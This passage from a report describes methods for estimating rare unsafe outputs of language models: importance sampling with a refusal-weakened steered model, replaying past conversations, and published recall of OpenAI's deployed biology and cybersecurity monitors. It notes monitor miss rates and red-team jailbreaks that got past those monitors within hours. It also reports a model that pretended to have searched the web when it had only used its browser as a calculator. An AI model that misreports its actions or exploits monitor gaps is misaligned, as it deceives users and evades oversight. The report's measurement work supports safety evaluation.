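The estimators also work for generated outputs, since they need only known selection probabilities and correct labels. How much labeling they save depends on how well the sampling score picks out misses. The filter's own score doesn't help find unsafe outputs that it rated as clearly safe, so a developer has good reason to sample with a different classifier's score, preferably one whose errors overlap little with the filter's. The weights prevent the second classifier's mistakes from biasing the estimate.

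Privacy makes it harder to get a representative sample of chatbot conversations than of public forum posts. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, estimated misbehaviour rates only from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A random sample of the remaining conversations can't show how often unsafe outputs occur in the excluded ones. Labellers also need to see the prompt, not just the output. Weighting by views matters less than on a forum, since most chatbot answers have only one reader.

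### Estimating rare unsafe outputs before release

Before release, a developer can sample the generator as often as the budget allows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why one answer per prompt isn't enough. The researchers gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, a judge rated that answer harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

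To estimate such small probabilities cheaply, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the generator itself. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then draw k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the difference:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(y_i) × p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here h is 1 if the judge rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability of the answer under the original model, and q(y) is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. Of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight p(y)/q(y) of 0.0002. Adding up the weights of the harmful answers and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's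 rate. Sampling from the original model would take 10,000 tries on average to produce one harmful answer.

The method works best when the two models differ just enough to make harm common. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' predictions for each token, and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. After the switch, both versions assign the same probabilities, so the later tokens don't affect the weights. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

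The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison is unreliable at that level because the brute-force figure came from 10,000 samples, which would include only about one harmful answer. The comparison also excluded requests for which brute-force sampling found no harmful answers.

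The estimate depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimated risk will be at least about 0.0001, even for a model that never does harm. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT as the judge, and human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* disagreed with most of its flags. If the judge misses a type of harm, that type adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

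Angell and colleagues tested generators without a filter, but the formula would also cover a filtered system if h equalled 1 only when an answer is harmful and the filter accepts it. It would then estimate uβ for the prompt, which is the risk under refuse on flag. The judge would have to recognise the harmful outputs that the filter missed.

A low estimate for one prompt says little about similar prompts. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million. Another model reworded the question 25 times without trying to get round the safety training, and the riskiest version had an estimated risk of 19%. To predict the worst case among n new prompts, Angell and colleagues use

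P(highest risk exceeds r) = 1 − F(r)^n

where F(r) is the share of prompts with a risk of r or less. Predictions from 30% of the reworded requests fitted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split probably puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for rare prompts instead of rare answers, without access to the model's weights. They generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, and produce variations whose responses are at least as extreme. Repeating this reaches rarer behaviour each round. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, four rounds reach behaviour that occurs for one prompt in 10,000. They tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers, for which severity is easy to score, and not on unsafe content.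 The prompts are strings of tokens drawn from an artificial distribution, so the estimated probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict rates in use.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can get a realistic mix of prompts by reusing past traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last reply and had the new model write its own. A language model graded the new replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the grades to forecast how often the model would misbehave in use. After release, they used the same grader to measure the real rates and check their forecasts.

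Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a real rate of 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test setup and the live system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

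The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so this check can't reveal harm that the grader misses. The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as Pinterest does with posts.

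### Published recall for deployed monitors

Some developers publish recall figures for the safety monitors they deploy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results for a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and a reasoning model decides whether to block them.

| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
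|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Overall, the monitor missed 5.2% of the high-risk biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity ones. If the overall figures count a case as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the response, the two checks often missed the same cases. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only about 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity ones.

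These miss rates don't represent live traffic because OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, combining borderline cases from real use, conversations that its investigators had found, and synthetic examples. OpenAI doesn't report the number of test cases or a false positive rate, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or see how many harmless conversations the monitor blocks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that, in tests of the model itself, error rates on the hardest prompts don't represent average traffic.

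In every round of testing OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. The testers had more access than real attackers would, including to the monitor's reasoning and verdicts in real time. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

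The GPT-5.6 card also uses replayed conversations to forecast how often the model itself will produce disallowed content. It forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. Multiplying this rate by one of the monitor's miss rates would not show how many violations reach users, because the monitor covers biology and cybersecurity, and its recall was measured on a different mix of cases. A usable estimate would need a violation rate and a miss rate for the same policy and traffic, or labels on a random sample of what the monitor accepted.
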